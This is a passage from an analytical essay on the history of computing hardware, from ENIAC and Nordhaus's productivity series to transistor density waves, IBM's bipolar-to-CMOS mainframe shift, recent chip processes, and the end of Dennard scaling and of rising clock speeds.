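| Raw speed, over the Mark I | 1,700-fold | 2,100-fold |
| Raw speed, over the Mark II | 625-fold | 270-fold |
| Per dollar after inflation, over the Mark I | 790-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Per dollar after inflation, over the Mark II | 330-fold | 140-fold |
| Per square foot, over the Bell Model V | – | 90- to 130-fold |
| Per kilowatt, over the Mark II (rough estimate) | 30-fold | 13-fold |

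All of these measures rose sharply, but energy efficiency rose least because every tube needed a heater. The Mark II estimate could be very wrong without changing the direction of the result. The five-ton Mark I would have had to run on about 100 watts to match ENIAC's additions per kilowatt.

Computing density by area rose about a hundredfold because each switch worked much faster, while the number of switches in a given space hardly changed. ENIAC had about 10 tubes per square foot of floor, BARK had about 11 relays, and the Bell installations had 6 to 9. ENIAC's tubes held 20 ten-digit numbers, and Nordhaus credits the earlier Mark I with about eight times as much memory.

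How much of ENIAC's extra speed users got depended on the job. ENIAC read 125 punched cards a minute, each holding eight numbers, or about 17 numbers a second. To add up a long list of numbers from cards, it would have spent nearly all its time waiting for the next card and finished about six times as fast as the Mark I's adding speed allowed. It came close to its full advantage on work such as shell trajectories, which required thousands of calculations from a few starting numbers.

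Later tube machines were smaller. EDVAC, ENIAC's successor at the same university, multiplied almost as fast with a fifth as many tubes. It drew 50 kilowatts and occupied 490 square feet, so it did more than three times as many multiplications per kilowatt and per square foot as ENIAC. The computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton occupied only 36 square feet, according to Weik, and drew 28 kilowatts. Since these machines still switched with tubes, better design accounts for much of this gain.

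### How Nordhaus compares a clerk with a computer

Two or three famous machines can't establish a trend. The fullest attempt at one is by Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the published version of the 2002 draft, which covers 253 devices from pencil and paper to personal computers. He sets the power of a clerk at 1. This clerk adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. One of the formulas he uses to put machines on the same scale comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec:

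computing power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8)

The numerator is an estimate of how much information each operation handles. Word length is the number of bits used for each number. The denominator is the average time per operation in a mix of seven additions for every multiplication. For machines from 1944 to 1972, Nordhaus also draws on a formula by Kenneth Knight of RAND, which includes time spent reading and printing. For later machines he uses instructions per second and then standard test programs.

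To get the cost of a calculation, he spreads the machine's price over its working life, adds operating costs, corrects for inflation and divides by computing power. He assumes a real interest rate of 10%, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year.

Errors could build up when so many scales are joined end to end. As a check, a colleague timed a personal computer on additions and multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a clerk by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times by the joined-up index, which is very close over a century and a half. The early data are weaker. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considers the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12, and estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three.

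The table gives the growth in computing power per dollar in both versions of the paper. The 2007 figures are converted from Nordhaus's logarithmic rates to ordinary yearly percentages.

| 2007 paper | Growth a year | 2002 draft | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 1850–1940 | −1.5% |
| 1945–55 | 57% | 1940–50 | 67% |
| 1955–65 | 53% | 1950–60 | 59% |
| 1965–75 | 44% | 1960–70 | 30% |
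| 1975–85 | 24% | 1970–80 | 29% |
| 1985–95 | 110% | 1980–90 | 70% |
| After 1995 | 84% | 1990–2001 | 80% |

In both versions, growth is almost zero before the war, at a rate statistically indistinguishable from zero, and very fast after it. Nordhaus placed the break at 1940 in the draft. In the 2007 paper he tested for the most likely year and got 1944, though the data can't distinguish it from neighbouring years.

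### A jump, a change of pace, or both

Nordhaus calls the break a discontinuity, but his regression and Nagy and colleagues' two-piece curve can only show a change in the rate of improvement. If the cost of computing had dropped a hundredfold overnight in 1945 and then fallen slowly, Nordhaus's regression would have shown a decade of fast improvement.

The appendix to the draft allows a more direct test, because it lists 14 machines from 1941 to 1949, seven built mainly with relays and seven mainly with tubes. The relay machines cost from $1,360 per unit of computing power (in 1996 dollars) for Konrad Zuse's Z3 to $19,100 for the Bell Model V. The tube machines cost from $12 for Cambridge University's EDSAC to $758 for IBM's SSEC. The ranges do not overlap, and the geometric means, about $6,900 and $83, differ by a factor of roughly 80. The tube machines are two years newer on average, but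 at post-war growth rates that explains only a factor of two or three.

Tubes were far cheaper per calculation than relays, but relay computers were expensive even compared with older machines. On Nordhaus's figures, the Mark I cost about as much per calculation as a clerk on 1890 wages. Ordinary office machines were cheaper. The cheapest before the war was a punched-card adding tabulator from 1907, at $889, while the IBM 601, a 1933 card machine that could multiply, came to $2,480. ENIAC came to $65. The Mark I cost about 230 times as much as that, but the tabulator, from four decades earlier, cost only 14 times as much.

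This choice of comparison affects the number of years ahead almost as much as the choice of growth rate does. The table uses four pre-war rates: the one from Nordhaus's regression, the rate of about 3% that he describes as close to growth in the economy as a whole, the tenfold gain every 20 years that AI Impacts reads from Muehlhauser and Rieber's data, and Kurzweil's doubling every three years.

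| Pre-war growth in computing power per dollar | ENIAC's lead over the trend from the Mark I (1944) | From the IBM 601 (1933) | From the adding tabulator (1907) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% a year | 900 years | 590 years | 400 years |
| 3% a year | 180 years | 110 years | 49 years |
| 12% a year | 45 years | 19 years | 16 years behind |
| 26% a year | 22 years | 3 years | 28 years behind |

Depending on the growth rate assumed, ENIAC could thus be nine centuries ahead of the trend or a generation behind it. No figure can be calculated from the 2002 draft's rate of −1.5%, because a trend that is getting worse never reaches the new level. The rates in the table are not equally likely, though. At 26% a year, the 1907 tabulator would have had successors thousands of times cheaper by 1944, and there is no sign of them in Nordhaus's list. Growth of a few percent a year fits his machines better, and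 at that rate ENIAC easily exceeds AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

Two other tube machines came between the relay computers and ENIAC, so the jump was less sudden than the table suggests. Nordhaus puts the cost of computing at $322 for the Atanasoff–Berry Computer of 1942 and $118 for the British codebreaking machine Colossus of 1943. If both figures are right, the cost fell in three large steps over about four years. The Colossus figure is doubtful because Nordhaus has no addition or multiplication times for it.

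The evidence of a jump is stronger for computing power alone, without cost. ENIAC scores about 450 times as high as the Mark I on Nordhaus's index and about 730 times as high as the 1907 tabulator. He estimates that computing power grew by 2.4% or 6.4% a year before the war, depending on the period. At those rates, ENIAC was between 67 and 250 years ahead of the trend, depending on the rate and which of the two earlier machines is the starting point.

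Growth in computing power per dollar also sped up, even among tube machines alone. EDSAC arrived three years after ENIAC and cost less than a fifth as much per calculation, a gain of about 75% a year. Growth then stayed above 20% a year for the rest of the century. The 1940s probably brought both a jump and faster growth, but the faster growth mattered more in the long run. At 57% a year, computing power per dollar grows 80-fold in under ten years, so the faster growth soon outweighed even a jump that size.

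A jump was possible because tubes had been improving for decades in another industry. ENIAC's builders used ordinary radio tubes, while others held back because they doubted that thousands of tubes could work together for long. If each tube had lasted an average of 1,000 hours, one of ENIAC's 17,468 would have failed about every three and a half minutes. By 1955, according to Weik, ENIAC ran for an average of 5.6 hours between errors, or about one error for every 11 tube-years of operation. Like the first transatlantic aeroplanes, tubes were already far ahead of the older technology when they became usable.

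### Transistors and integrated circuits

A transistor controls current inside a solid piece of semiconductor, so it needs neither a vacuum nor a heater. Engineers could therefore expect smaller, cooler and more reliable machines. The first transistor computers in Nordhaus's appendix were slow. The Japanese ETL Mark III of 1956 did 1,800 additions a second, while IBM's 704, a tube machine of the same year, did 42,000. However, the ETL Mark III cost only $8,000, so its cost per calculation was lower than that of any earlier machine on the list.

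The cost ranges of tube and transistor machines overlap heavily, so the test that separated tubes from relays doesn't separate them. The appendix classes five machines from 1956 to 1962 as tube-built, at $0.39 to $66 per unit of computing power, and seven as transistor-built, at $0.12 to $9.24. On average, the transistor machines cost about a quarter as much per unit, but they were also two years newer, and normal growth accounts for more than half of that gap. The remaining gain is less than twofold, much smaller than the variation between machines.

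IBM's large scientific computers show the same pattern. Between the 704 and the transistorised 7090 of 1959, the cost per calculation fell from $3.10 to $1.26, a gain of about 35% a year, which is slower than the trend for the decade. Transistors may well have brought a jump in computing density by volume or by energy, but Nordhaus's series covers only cost and speed, so it would not show this.

Integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip, began to replace single transistors in computers in the second half of the 1960s. Nordhaus doesn't give them a separate category. His transistor category runs to 1979 and his microprocessor category begins in 1971, so any effect has to be inferred from the dates. IBM's 360/44 offered the cheapest computing on his list in 1966, at $0.0108 per unit, and no machine was cheaper per unit until the Altair, a hobbyist's kit, at $0.0080 in 1974.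 An unusually low figure for the 360/44 could exaggerate this pause, but even from the CDC 6600 supercomputer of 1964 to the Altair, the best price improved only about 13% a year.

Operating costs reduced the gain from chips. Digital's PDP-8 minicomputer of 1965 used individual transistors, and Data General's Nova of 1969 used integrated circuits. The Nova's hardware provided 12 times as much computing power per dollar as the PDP-8's, a gain of nearly 90% a year. The total cost per unit of computing power fell only sixfold, because people still had to run the machine, and operating costs made up over 90% of the Nova's total. Even the 12-fold gain put the Nova less than two years ahead of where growth of 55% a year would have.

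Integrated circuits therefore spread through the industry while the average computer was improving relatively slowly. According to AI Impacts, a 2001 draft of Nordhaus's paper had growth below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% after 1980. The 2007 paper instead puts the slowest growth in 1975–85. Nordhaus says he could not determine when the slowdown happened or why. The slowdown is unlikely to come only from his choice of formulas. AI Impacts reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom also found slower growth in the 1970s and 1980s, using a different set of prices.

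The next large change of pace came around 1985, without a new kind of switch. Nordhaus points out that the gains of the three decades before his 2007 paper came from improving the microprocessor, which Intel had introduced in 1971.

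## Transistor density on chips, 1959–2026

Microprocessors improved for decades after 1971 because manufacturers kept fitting more transistors on each chip. Moore's law describes the growth in this transistor count. The count can rise because transistors get smaller or because chips get bigger, but only smaller transistors raise the density. If a manufacturer uses the same technology to make a chip with twice the area and twice the transistors, the density doesn't change.

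Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, separated the effects of density and chip area for chips from Intel and from Fairchild Semiconductor, where Gordon Moore directed research before Intel. The transistor count on the leading chips doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later, while chip area doubled every 8.3 years. In the later period, the count doubled 0.48 times a year and the area 0.12 times, which leaves 0.36 doublings a year for density, or one every 33 months. Bigger chips account for about a quarter of the later growth in the count and a seventh of the earlier growth.

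### Three curves for the same chips

For each year from 1959 to 2013, Burg and Ausubel took the densest chip they could find, which gives at most 55 data points. The series ends in 2013 because Intel stopped publishing transistor counts and chip sizes in 2014. Burg and Ausubel then fitted three kinds of curve to the data.

One curve is an exponential with two growth rates, in which density doubles every 17 months from 1959 and every 33 months from 1973. Another is the sum of two S-curves, with midpoints in 1979 and 2008, each of which takes 9.5 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. On this curve, density almost stops growing in the mid-1980s, and by 2013 it is nearing a ceiling of about 10 million transistors per square millimetre. The last curve is the sum of six S-curves, which take about six years on average to make the same climb.

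| Curve | Adjustable numbers | Typical error | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential with two rates | about 5 | 0.071 | −26 |
| Two S-curves | 6 | 0.034 | −40 |
| Six S-curves | 18 | 0.008 | −46 |

AICc, the corrected Akaike information criterion, is a score for comparing curves of different complexity. A curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits better, even if the extra numbers only trace noise, so the score adds a charge for each one:

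AICc = −2 ln L + 2k + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

L is the probability of the data if the fitted curve is right, k is the number of adjustable numbers and n is the number of data points. A lower score is better. With 55 points, the penalty for adjustable numbers is about 14 for two S-curves and 55 for six. If one curve scores lower than another by D, the data support it more strongly by a factor of e^(D/2). On the published scores, the data support two S-curves over the exponential by a factor of about 1,100, and six S-curves over two by a factor of 20.

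Burg and Ausubel conclude from the six-wave fit that density rose at least tenfold in about six years during each wave and then hardly grew for at least three. Transistors shrank quickly during only about two-thirds of their history. Even if all six waves are real, density at the end of a six-year rise would be three years ahead of its average trend, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a jump.

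### The manufacturing steps behind the waves

Burg and Ausubel connect their waves to inventions in chipmaking, each of which made room for more transistors in a different way.

The first advance was the planar process, which Fairchild used to develop the first commercial planar transistor in 1959. Earlier transistors stood up from the silicon, and workers attached their wires one at a time. With the new process, the manufacturer grows a layer of oxide over a flat slice of silicon and opens tiny windows in it by photolithography, shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. Impurities enter through the windows and form the transistors. All the contacts are on the flat top surface, so metal lines printed over the oxide can connect many transistors side by side.

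The metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistor, sold from 1964, switches when a voltage on an electrode called the gate opens a channel in the silicon underneath. The older bipolar transistor sends current through layers of differently treated silicon and needs a barrier around it to keep current from leaking to its neighbours. MOS circuits take less space, according to *The History of the Mainframe* by retired IBM engineers Guadagno, Nasser and Price, because a bipolar logic gate may need many components, including resistors, while the simplest logic gate in CMOS (complementary MOS, which pairs two opposite kinds of MOS transistor) needs only two transistors and no barriers. MOS chips were already denser and cheaper to make than bipolar chips by 1964, according to Etiemble's *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022).

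Early MOS transistors had aluminium gates, which could not withstand the heat needed to form the rest of the transistor. Manufacturers had to add the gate last and make it overlap the parts on either side in case it was slightly misaligned. A silicon gate withstands the heat, so it can go on first and act as the mask for those parts, which then line up with its edges. This removes the need for overlap, and the silicon can also serve as an extra layer of wiring. Intel used silicon gates in its first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971.

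High-density MOS, which Intel used for the 8086 in 1978, shortened the transistor's channel and thinned its oxide together, so that a smaller transistor still switched properly. In the 1990s, chipmakers adopted deep-ultraviolet lithography, which replaced mercury lamps with lasers of shorter wavelength. Shorter waves blur the edges of a pattern less, so they can print finer lines.

The table compares the date of each invention with the start of the wave it is supposed to have caused. The start is the year the wave reached 10% of its ceiling, calculated from Burg and Ausubel's midpoints and climbing times.

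| Wave | Start | Midpoint | Ceiling (transistors per mm²) | Linked to | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1963 | 1966 | 18 | Planar process | 1959 |
| B | 1969 | 1972 | 350 | MOS transistor | 1964 |
| C | 1976 | 1980 | 2,800 | Silicon gate | 1971 |
| D | 1988 | 1991 | 31,000 | High-density MOS | 1978 |
| E | 1997 | 1999 | 680,000 | Intel's 486 processor | 1989 |
| F | 2003 | 2008 | about 9 million | Deep-ultraviolet lithography | 1990s |

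Burg and Ausubel don't say which wave high-density MOS belongs to, but only D is left. High-density MOS would fit better with wave C, which was already rising when the 8086 came out. The 486 is a product rather than a way of making chips. The lags range from about four years to ten, and chipmakers introduced something important every few years, so almost any wave would have a plausible invention in the decade before it.

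### How well the six waves hold up

The six-wave model has 18 adjustable parameters, fitted to at most 55 data points. AICc penalizes the model for those parameters, but not for the search that came before the fit. Burg and Ausubel wrote a program to look for a sharp rise followed by at least four years of little growth, and set it to favor steady stretches, so it would tend to find plateaus.

The scores are also puzzling. The typical error fell from 0.034 with two waves to 0.008 with six, which should have improved the score by nearly 120 if the errors follow a bell curve, but the published improvement is 6. The ranking may well be right, but Burg and Ausubel don't print the formula they used, so the factors of 1,100 and 20 deserve little weight.

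The usual form of AICc also assumes that each year's error is independent of the last. Burg and Ausubel reject the exponential partly because its errors run in streaks. But streaks are likely in such a series, because a manufacturer may use the same process for several years. Fifty-five yearly records therefore contain less information than 55 independent measurements would.

Some of the flat years may only reflect the timing of Intel's launches. Sood and colleagues' step-and-wait data have the same problem, but it is worse here because this series follows only Intel, so it stays flat even if a competitor is selling a denser chip.

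Three of the published ceilings fall outside their confidence intervals. In the two-wave fit, the first ceiling is 3.0 on a logarithmic scale, or 1,000 transistors per square millimetre, but its interval runs from about 2,800 to 3,200. In the six-wave fit, wave E's ceiling is slightly above its interval. Wave F's ceiling is 9.95, or 8.9 billion transistors per square millimetre, but its interval is 8 to 10 million. The 9.95 is probably a misprint for 6.95, the value used in the table above. The other two may also be errors, but anyone rebuilding the curves has to guess the correct values.

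With that correction, summing the six curves with Burg and Ausubel's own formula gives a much smoother result than their description suggests. Growth drops below 20% a year only once before 2008, between 1981 and 1986, when it falls to about 9%. At other times, the next wave is already large enough to fill the gap, as happens with any overlapping S-curves. The two-wave fit has the same pause in the 1980s, so that plateau is the best supported. Intel released only two new generations of its main processor line in those years, the 286 in 1982 and the 386 in 1985, so even this pause may reflect Intel more than chipmaking in general.

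A series based on manufacturing processes avoids the launch problem. Soft Machines' *Moore’s Law, past and future*, a blog post about the limits of miniaturisation, estimates the smallest possible area of a transistor in each process generation since 1994. It multiplies the minimum distance between neighbouring wires by the distance from one gate to the next. Density measured this way doubled every 2.2 years until 2002 and then slowed slightly until 2009. A new transistor shape, the finFET, kept the trend going for roughly another decade. In a finFET the channel stands upright like a fin, with the gate around it, so the gate can control a smaller transistor. The series has only one point per generation, so it cannot rule out short pauses, but it shows nothing like a tenfold climb followed by a plateau.

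Between 1994 and 2002, density on this measure grew about 12-fold, while Burg and Ausubel's summed curves grow about 22-fold. Memory may explain part of the difference. Processors gained a lot of on-chip memory in this period, and memory cells pack more tightly than logic because they repeat one small pattern. Adding memory can therefore raise average density even if no transistor shrinks.

Two IBM mainframe processors suggest how much extra on-chip memory can raise average transistor density. The 1997 model had 7.8 million transistors on a chip 17 millimetres square, according to Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, or about 27,000 per square millimetre. For the 1998 model, Slegel and Averill (1999), two of its designers, give about 25 million transistors on a smaller chip, or 116,000 per square millimetre. Average density therefore rose more than fourfold in about a year. The finest features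 shrank only from 0.28 to 0.25 micrometres, which would raise density by about a quarter. But the amount of fast memory on the chip quadrupled, and this memory held 13 million of the 25 million transistors, compared with seven million for logic.

### Mainframes move from bipolar to CMOS chips

Those two processors came near the end of a changeover from bipolar to CMOS transistors. Until the early 1990s, IBM built its mainframes from bipolar chips because they were the fastest available. But a bipolar logic gate draws a significant current even when it isn't switching, while a CMOS gate of that period used almost no power at rest. As engineers packed bipolar gates more closely, the heat became harder to remove. Bipolar chips were producing 15 to 25 watts per square centimetre when mainframe makers turned almost universally to liquid-cooled modules in the mid-1980s, according to Electronics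 Cooling's *Computer related thermal packaging at the millenial divide* (2000). Guadagno and colleagues put the heat from one of IBM's modules at about 2,700 watts.

Meanwhile, CMOS microprocessors were becoming much cheaper. *Teardown of a logic chip from a vintage IBM ES/9000 mainframe* (2021) compares a typical $1.5 million bipolar mainframe with a $10,000 computer built around Intel's 486. The mainframe was about twice as fast, so each unit of speed cost 75 times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a mainframe also offered fast memory, fast connections to disks and an advanced operating system. One of the mainframe's chips held about 85,000 transistors, while a 486 held over a million.

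Bipolar chips were also improving more slowly than CMOS. Helmut Schettler, who was responsible for CMOS chip design at IBM's laboratory in Böblingen, told Computable that CMOS could double in speed every two years, while bipolar took five. Guadagno and colleagues recall 18 months for CMOS and about four years for bipolar, and add that IBM could not afford the factory for another bipolar generation.

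IBM therefore switched to a technology that was still much slower. Its first large CMOS mainframes, in 1994, ran at 20 MIPS (million instructions per second) per processor, compared with about 60 for bipolar machines. Schettler said IBM wanted only to cut costs, not to match bipolar speed. Customers who needed faster machines could still buy bipolar ones from IBM, or link several CMOS systems together.

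CMOS started at a third of bipolar speed, a gap of 1.58 doublings. At Schettler's rate for CMOS, a doubling every two years, it would catch up in 3.2 years, in early 1997, if bipolar speed stayed at 60 MIPS. If bipolar speed kept doubling every five years, CMOS would gain only 0.3 of a doubling a year and would catch up in 5.3 years, in 1999.

Both forecasts were close. IBM had stopped improving its bipolar processors, and its fourth CMOS generation, the G4, reached 63 MIPS per processor in June 1997, Tech Monitor reported at the launch. According to Nextgov's *IBM rolls out new CMOS products* (1997), the G4 was the first CMOS line to exceed the capacity of IBM's largest bipolar mainframe. IBM announced the end of bipolar development at the same time. Hitachi, however, had kept improving its bipolar chips. Its Skyline machines ran at 120 MIPS per processor, or 140 to 150 according to the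 journalist Timothy Prickett Morgan, when IBM's CMOS machines were far slower. Computable cites an estimate that Hitachi's share of the mainframe market rose from 7% to 22% in 1996. IBM caught up with Skyline in 1998, when its next generation, the G5, reached about 150 MIPS, although the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Shift of mainframe CPUs to CMOS* dates parity to 1999.

The speed of the largest machines did not jump ahead of its earlier trend. In Guadagno and colleagues' figures, IBM's largest system went from 5 MIPS in 1980 to 405 in 1993, or about 40% a year. The first CMOS system reached only 66 MIPS. Capacity was back up to 413 by 1996, reached 505 in 1997 and more than doubled to 1,148 in 1998. Even then, it was about two years behind the 1980–1993 trend, which would have reached about 2,200 MIPS by 1998.

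The physical densities changed far more. Guadagno and colleagues compare IBM's last bipolar system with its CMOS systems of 1997 and 1998.

| | Last bipolar system | CMOS systems, 1997–98 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5,960 | 30 |
| Modules | 56 | 1 |
| Floor space (square feet) | 672 | 52 |
| Power (kilovolt-amperes) | 144 | 5 |
| Speed (MIPS) | about 465 | 440, then 1,040 |

Even at 440 MIPS, the CMOS system did about 12 times as much work per square foot and 27 times as much per unit of power. At 1,040 MIPS, it did about 29 and 64 times as much. These ratios are rough, because one column covers two generations and the figures come from talk slides. Still, computing density by area and by energy rose greatly within about five years, during a changeover in which speed fell behind its trend.

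Computable estimated that a CMOS mainframe cost about a tenth as much to make as a bipolar one, but buyers saw a much smaller saving. In May 1998, Prickett Morgan expected IBM's CMOS-based G5 to sell for about $6,000 per MIPS, compared with $8,000 for Hitachi's bipolar machines. IBM may have kept part of the saving as profit, and the price may also have covered software, service and other costs that don't depend on the type of transistor.

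The relief from heat was also temporary. CMOS at first used about a tenth as much power as bipolar chips, so mainframes could go back to air cooling. By 2005, CMOS modules gave off as much heat per unit area as the last water-cooled bipolar modules, according to Electronics Cooling's *Liquid cooling is back* (2005). IBM began selling a water-cooled door for its racks that year. Electronics Cooling's *Evolution of Air and Water Cooling for Electronic Systems* describes a 2008 supercomputer in which IBM went back to piping water to the processors themselves.

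### Whether a new wave came after 2021

Burg and Ausubel wrote in 2021 that the next burst of miniaturisation was due, and suggested that demand for AI might pay for it. They fitted an S-curve through the midpoints of their six waves and concluded that density might level off after one or two more waves. They call this a speculative leap, which seems right because the curve is based on only six points.

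Intel, the company Burg and Ausubel had followed, planned to sell chips from its 10-nanometre process in 2016 but did not ship them in large numbers until 2019. By Intel's figures, the process fitted about 100 million transistors into a square millimetre of logic, 2.7 times as many as its 14-nanometre process of 2014. At Burg and Ausubel's later rate of one doubling every 33 months, a 2.7-fold gain should take about four years. Intel took five, so the unusually large step left it about a year behind the trend. Etiemble sees the delay as a sign of both technical and financial limits, and notes that by 2021 only TSMC (a Taiwanese company that makes chips for others) and Samsung could produce the most advanced generations.

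The strongest candidate for a new wave was extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which TSMC was using for its 5-nanometre process by 2020. It cut the wavelength of the light from 193 to 13.5 nanometres in one step. TSMC claimed that logic density rose about 1.8-fold over its 7-nanometre process, whereas density would have risen about 200-fold if features had shrunk in proportion to the wavelength. Chipmakers had already learned to print features much smaller than the old wavelength by exposing the same layer several times, so the new light mainly let them keep shrinking features with fewer exposures. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines, which cost more than $100 million each according to Soft Machines.

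Progress then slowed. TSMC claimed about 1.6 times the logic density for the main version of its 3-nanometre process, but only about 1.15 times the overall chip density for the 2-nanometre process that entered production in late 2025. The combined gain is less than a doubling in five years, whereas each of Burg and Ausubel's waves brought at least a tenfold gain in six years. Soft Machines also finds a slowdown, based on the spacing of wires and gates, which levels off markedly at 2 nanometres. The transistor's shape changed again in that generation, to stacked strips of silicon surrounded by the gate, but this did not by itself restore the old pace.

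The names of process generations hide some of this slowdown. They once followed gate length, but they stopped matching any real dimension after finFETs arrived, and Soft Machines describes them as marketing. Processes with the same label can also differ widely in density. In early 2025, the analysis firm TechInsights estimated the densest logic at 313 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's 2-nanometre process, 231 million for Samsung's, and 238 million for Intel's rival process, 18A. These are peak figures for small blocks of logic, whereas Burg and Ausubel averaged over whole chips, so comparing the new numbers with their ceiling of about 9 million would greatly exaggerate progress since 2013.

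Whole chips, especially those with a lot of memory, have gained less density than logic has because on-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking. A standard memory cell takes up about 0.021 square micrometres in TSMC's 5-nanometre process and the same area in the main version of its 3-nanometre process. If a chip is half memory and half logic by area, and only the logic becomes 1.6 times as dense, the chip shrinks to 81% of its old area and its average density rises only 1.23-fold. In the 1990s, by contrast, adding memory made the average density of a processor rise faster than its transistors shrank.

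Further gains may have to come from building upwards. According to Soft Machines' summary, the 2023 edition of the industry's international roadmap projects that manufacturers will stack the two transistors of a CMOS pair around 2031, which would roughly double the density. After that, it projects more layers of circuits on the same area of silicon, but no further reduction in dimensions.

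## When density and speed parted: processors and supercomputers after 2000

Until about 2004, processors with smaller transistors were usually faster. After that, chipmakers kept fitting more transistors into each square millimetre, but clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, stopped rising. Speed can also jump without a comparable jump in density. In 2002 a Japanese supercomputer was five times as fast as the previous record holder, and smaller transistors can explain only a small part of its lead.

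### Why smaller transistors used to be faster

The link between size and speed follows from a rule that IBM engineers worked out in the 1970s. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, showed that a MOS transistor keeps working in the same way if its makers divide every length and voltage by a factor k and multiply the concentration of impurities in the silicon by k. Because voltage and distance shrink together, the electric field stays the same, so electrons move at the same speed and cross the shorter channel in less time. The team tested this by making transistors in two sizes with k = 5, thinning the insulation under the gate from 100 to 20 nanometres. After they allowed for the factor of five in voltage and current, the two sets of measurements nearly matched.

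The effects on a whole chip follow in four steps:

- Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its old area, so k² times as many fit in the same space.
- Capacitance, the charge that a transistor and its wires hold per volt, falls to 1/k.
- Current also falls to 1/k. The switching time is voltage × capacitance / current, so it falls to 1/k, and the clock can run k times as fast.
- The power each transistor uses is voltage × current, so it falls to 1/k².

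There are k² times as many transistors in each square millimetre, and each uses 1/k² of the power, so the heat from that square millimetre doesn't change. The same result comes from the usual formula for a chip's power:

power per area = transistors per area × capacitance × clock frequency × voltage²

= k² × 1/k × k × 1/k² = 1

According to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012), the scaling factor k has typically been 1.4 for one process generation. Each generation could therefore fit twice as many transistors in the same area, each switching 1.4 times as often, without producing more heat. That is 2.7 times as much switching per square millimetre and per watt.

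The blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (Shape of Code, 2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because a chip with ever more transistors would eventually have melted. That seems right for chips that run all their transistors at full speed. But density kept rising after Dennard scaling failed, because engineers found ways to use the extra transistors less intensively.

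### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold, the current falls exponentially but doesn't stop completely. How steeply it falls depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't make the current fall faster. Dennard and colleagues had already noticed this in 1974. They considered cooling the chip in proportion to k, but a chip that works at room temperature still leaks current.

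The leakage was negligible while thresholds were high, but it grows quickly as they fall. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, equate a tenfold difference in leakage with about 100 millivolts of threshold voltage in a hot chip. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 volts would multiply the leakage by about ten in every transistor that is switched off. If the threshold stays the same, the supply voltage can't fall much either, because a transistor switches slowly when its supply is only a little above its threshold. By the 90-nanometre generation, fast chips ran at 1 to 1.2 volts, and reducing both voltages further would have raised the total power needed for the same performance.

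The insulation under the gate was also reaching its limit. By 2004 the most critical parts of a transistor were only five or six layers of atoms thick and were leaking current, according to *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*, The Kurzweil Library's summary of a New York Times report. Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, said that "classical scaling is dead."

The table repeats the calculation for one generation with k = 1.4, first with falling voltage and then with fixed voltage. Both calculations use Dennard, Cai and Kumar's assumption that the clock speeds up by k.

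| Multiplied by, per generation | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 2 | 2 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Power per area | 1 | 2 |

With the voltage fixed, heat per square millimetre doubles in one generation and quadruples in two.

Chips were already hot by then. In 2005, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues reported in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the power per area of microprocessors had risen 30-fold since the mid-1980s. Manufacturers had kept the supply at 5 volts until about 1994, which was possible because the move to CMOS had saved so much power. The voltage then fell roughly in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre, until the 130-nanometre generation. But designers were also doubling clock frequency in each generation, partly by splitting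 each instruction into more and shorter steps. Faster transistors alone would have raised the frequency only 1.4-fold. When frequency doubles, power per area rises about 1.4-fold per generation even if voltage falls in proportion to feature size. So the clock speeds of the 1990s came partly from better transistors and partly from using up the available cooling capacity, which could not be repeated.

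None of this surprised specialists. A forum comment, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, cites a 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi that discusses the threshold problem in its guidelines for the years to 2004. According to the comment, engineers didn't know whether someone would find a way round the problem.

### The end of rising clock speeds

Intel's 8088 processor of 1979 ran at 5 megahertz, and its fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz. Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* describes this as a more than 750-fold increase over 25 years, or about 30% a year. At that rate, a processor in 2026 would run at about 1,300 gigahertz, but those in LineShine, the fastest supercomputer of 2026, run at 1.55 gigahertz.

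The run ended with two cancellations in 2004. Intel first dropped Tejas, the planned successor to its Pentium 4 line, and brought forward its first dual-core chips by 12 to 18 months. A dual-core chip has two complete processors, called cores, side by side. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* attributes the decision to the difficulty of making high-frequency processors in the new 90-nanometre process and to their power consumption. Intel denied this. A spokesperson said the company had found it could deliver dual-core chips sooner, according to IT World Canada, which also mentions reports that Tejas and a related server chip, Jayhawk, drew even more power than the Pentium 4 then on sale. In October Intel also cancelled a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4. It gave no specific reason, but an analyst blamed power and heat (Semiconductor Digest, 2004).

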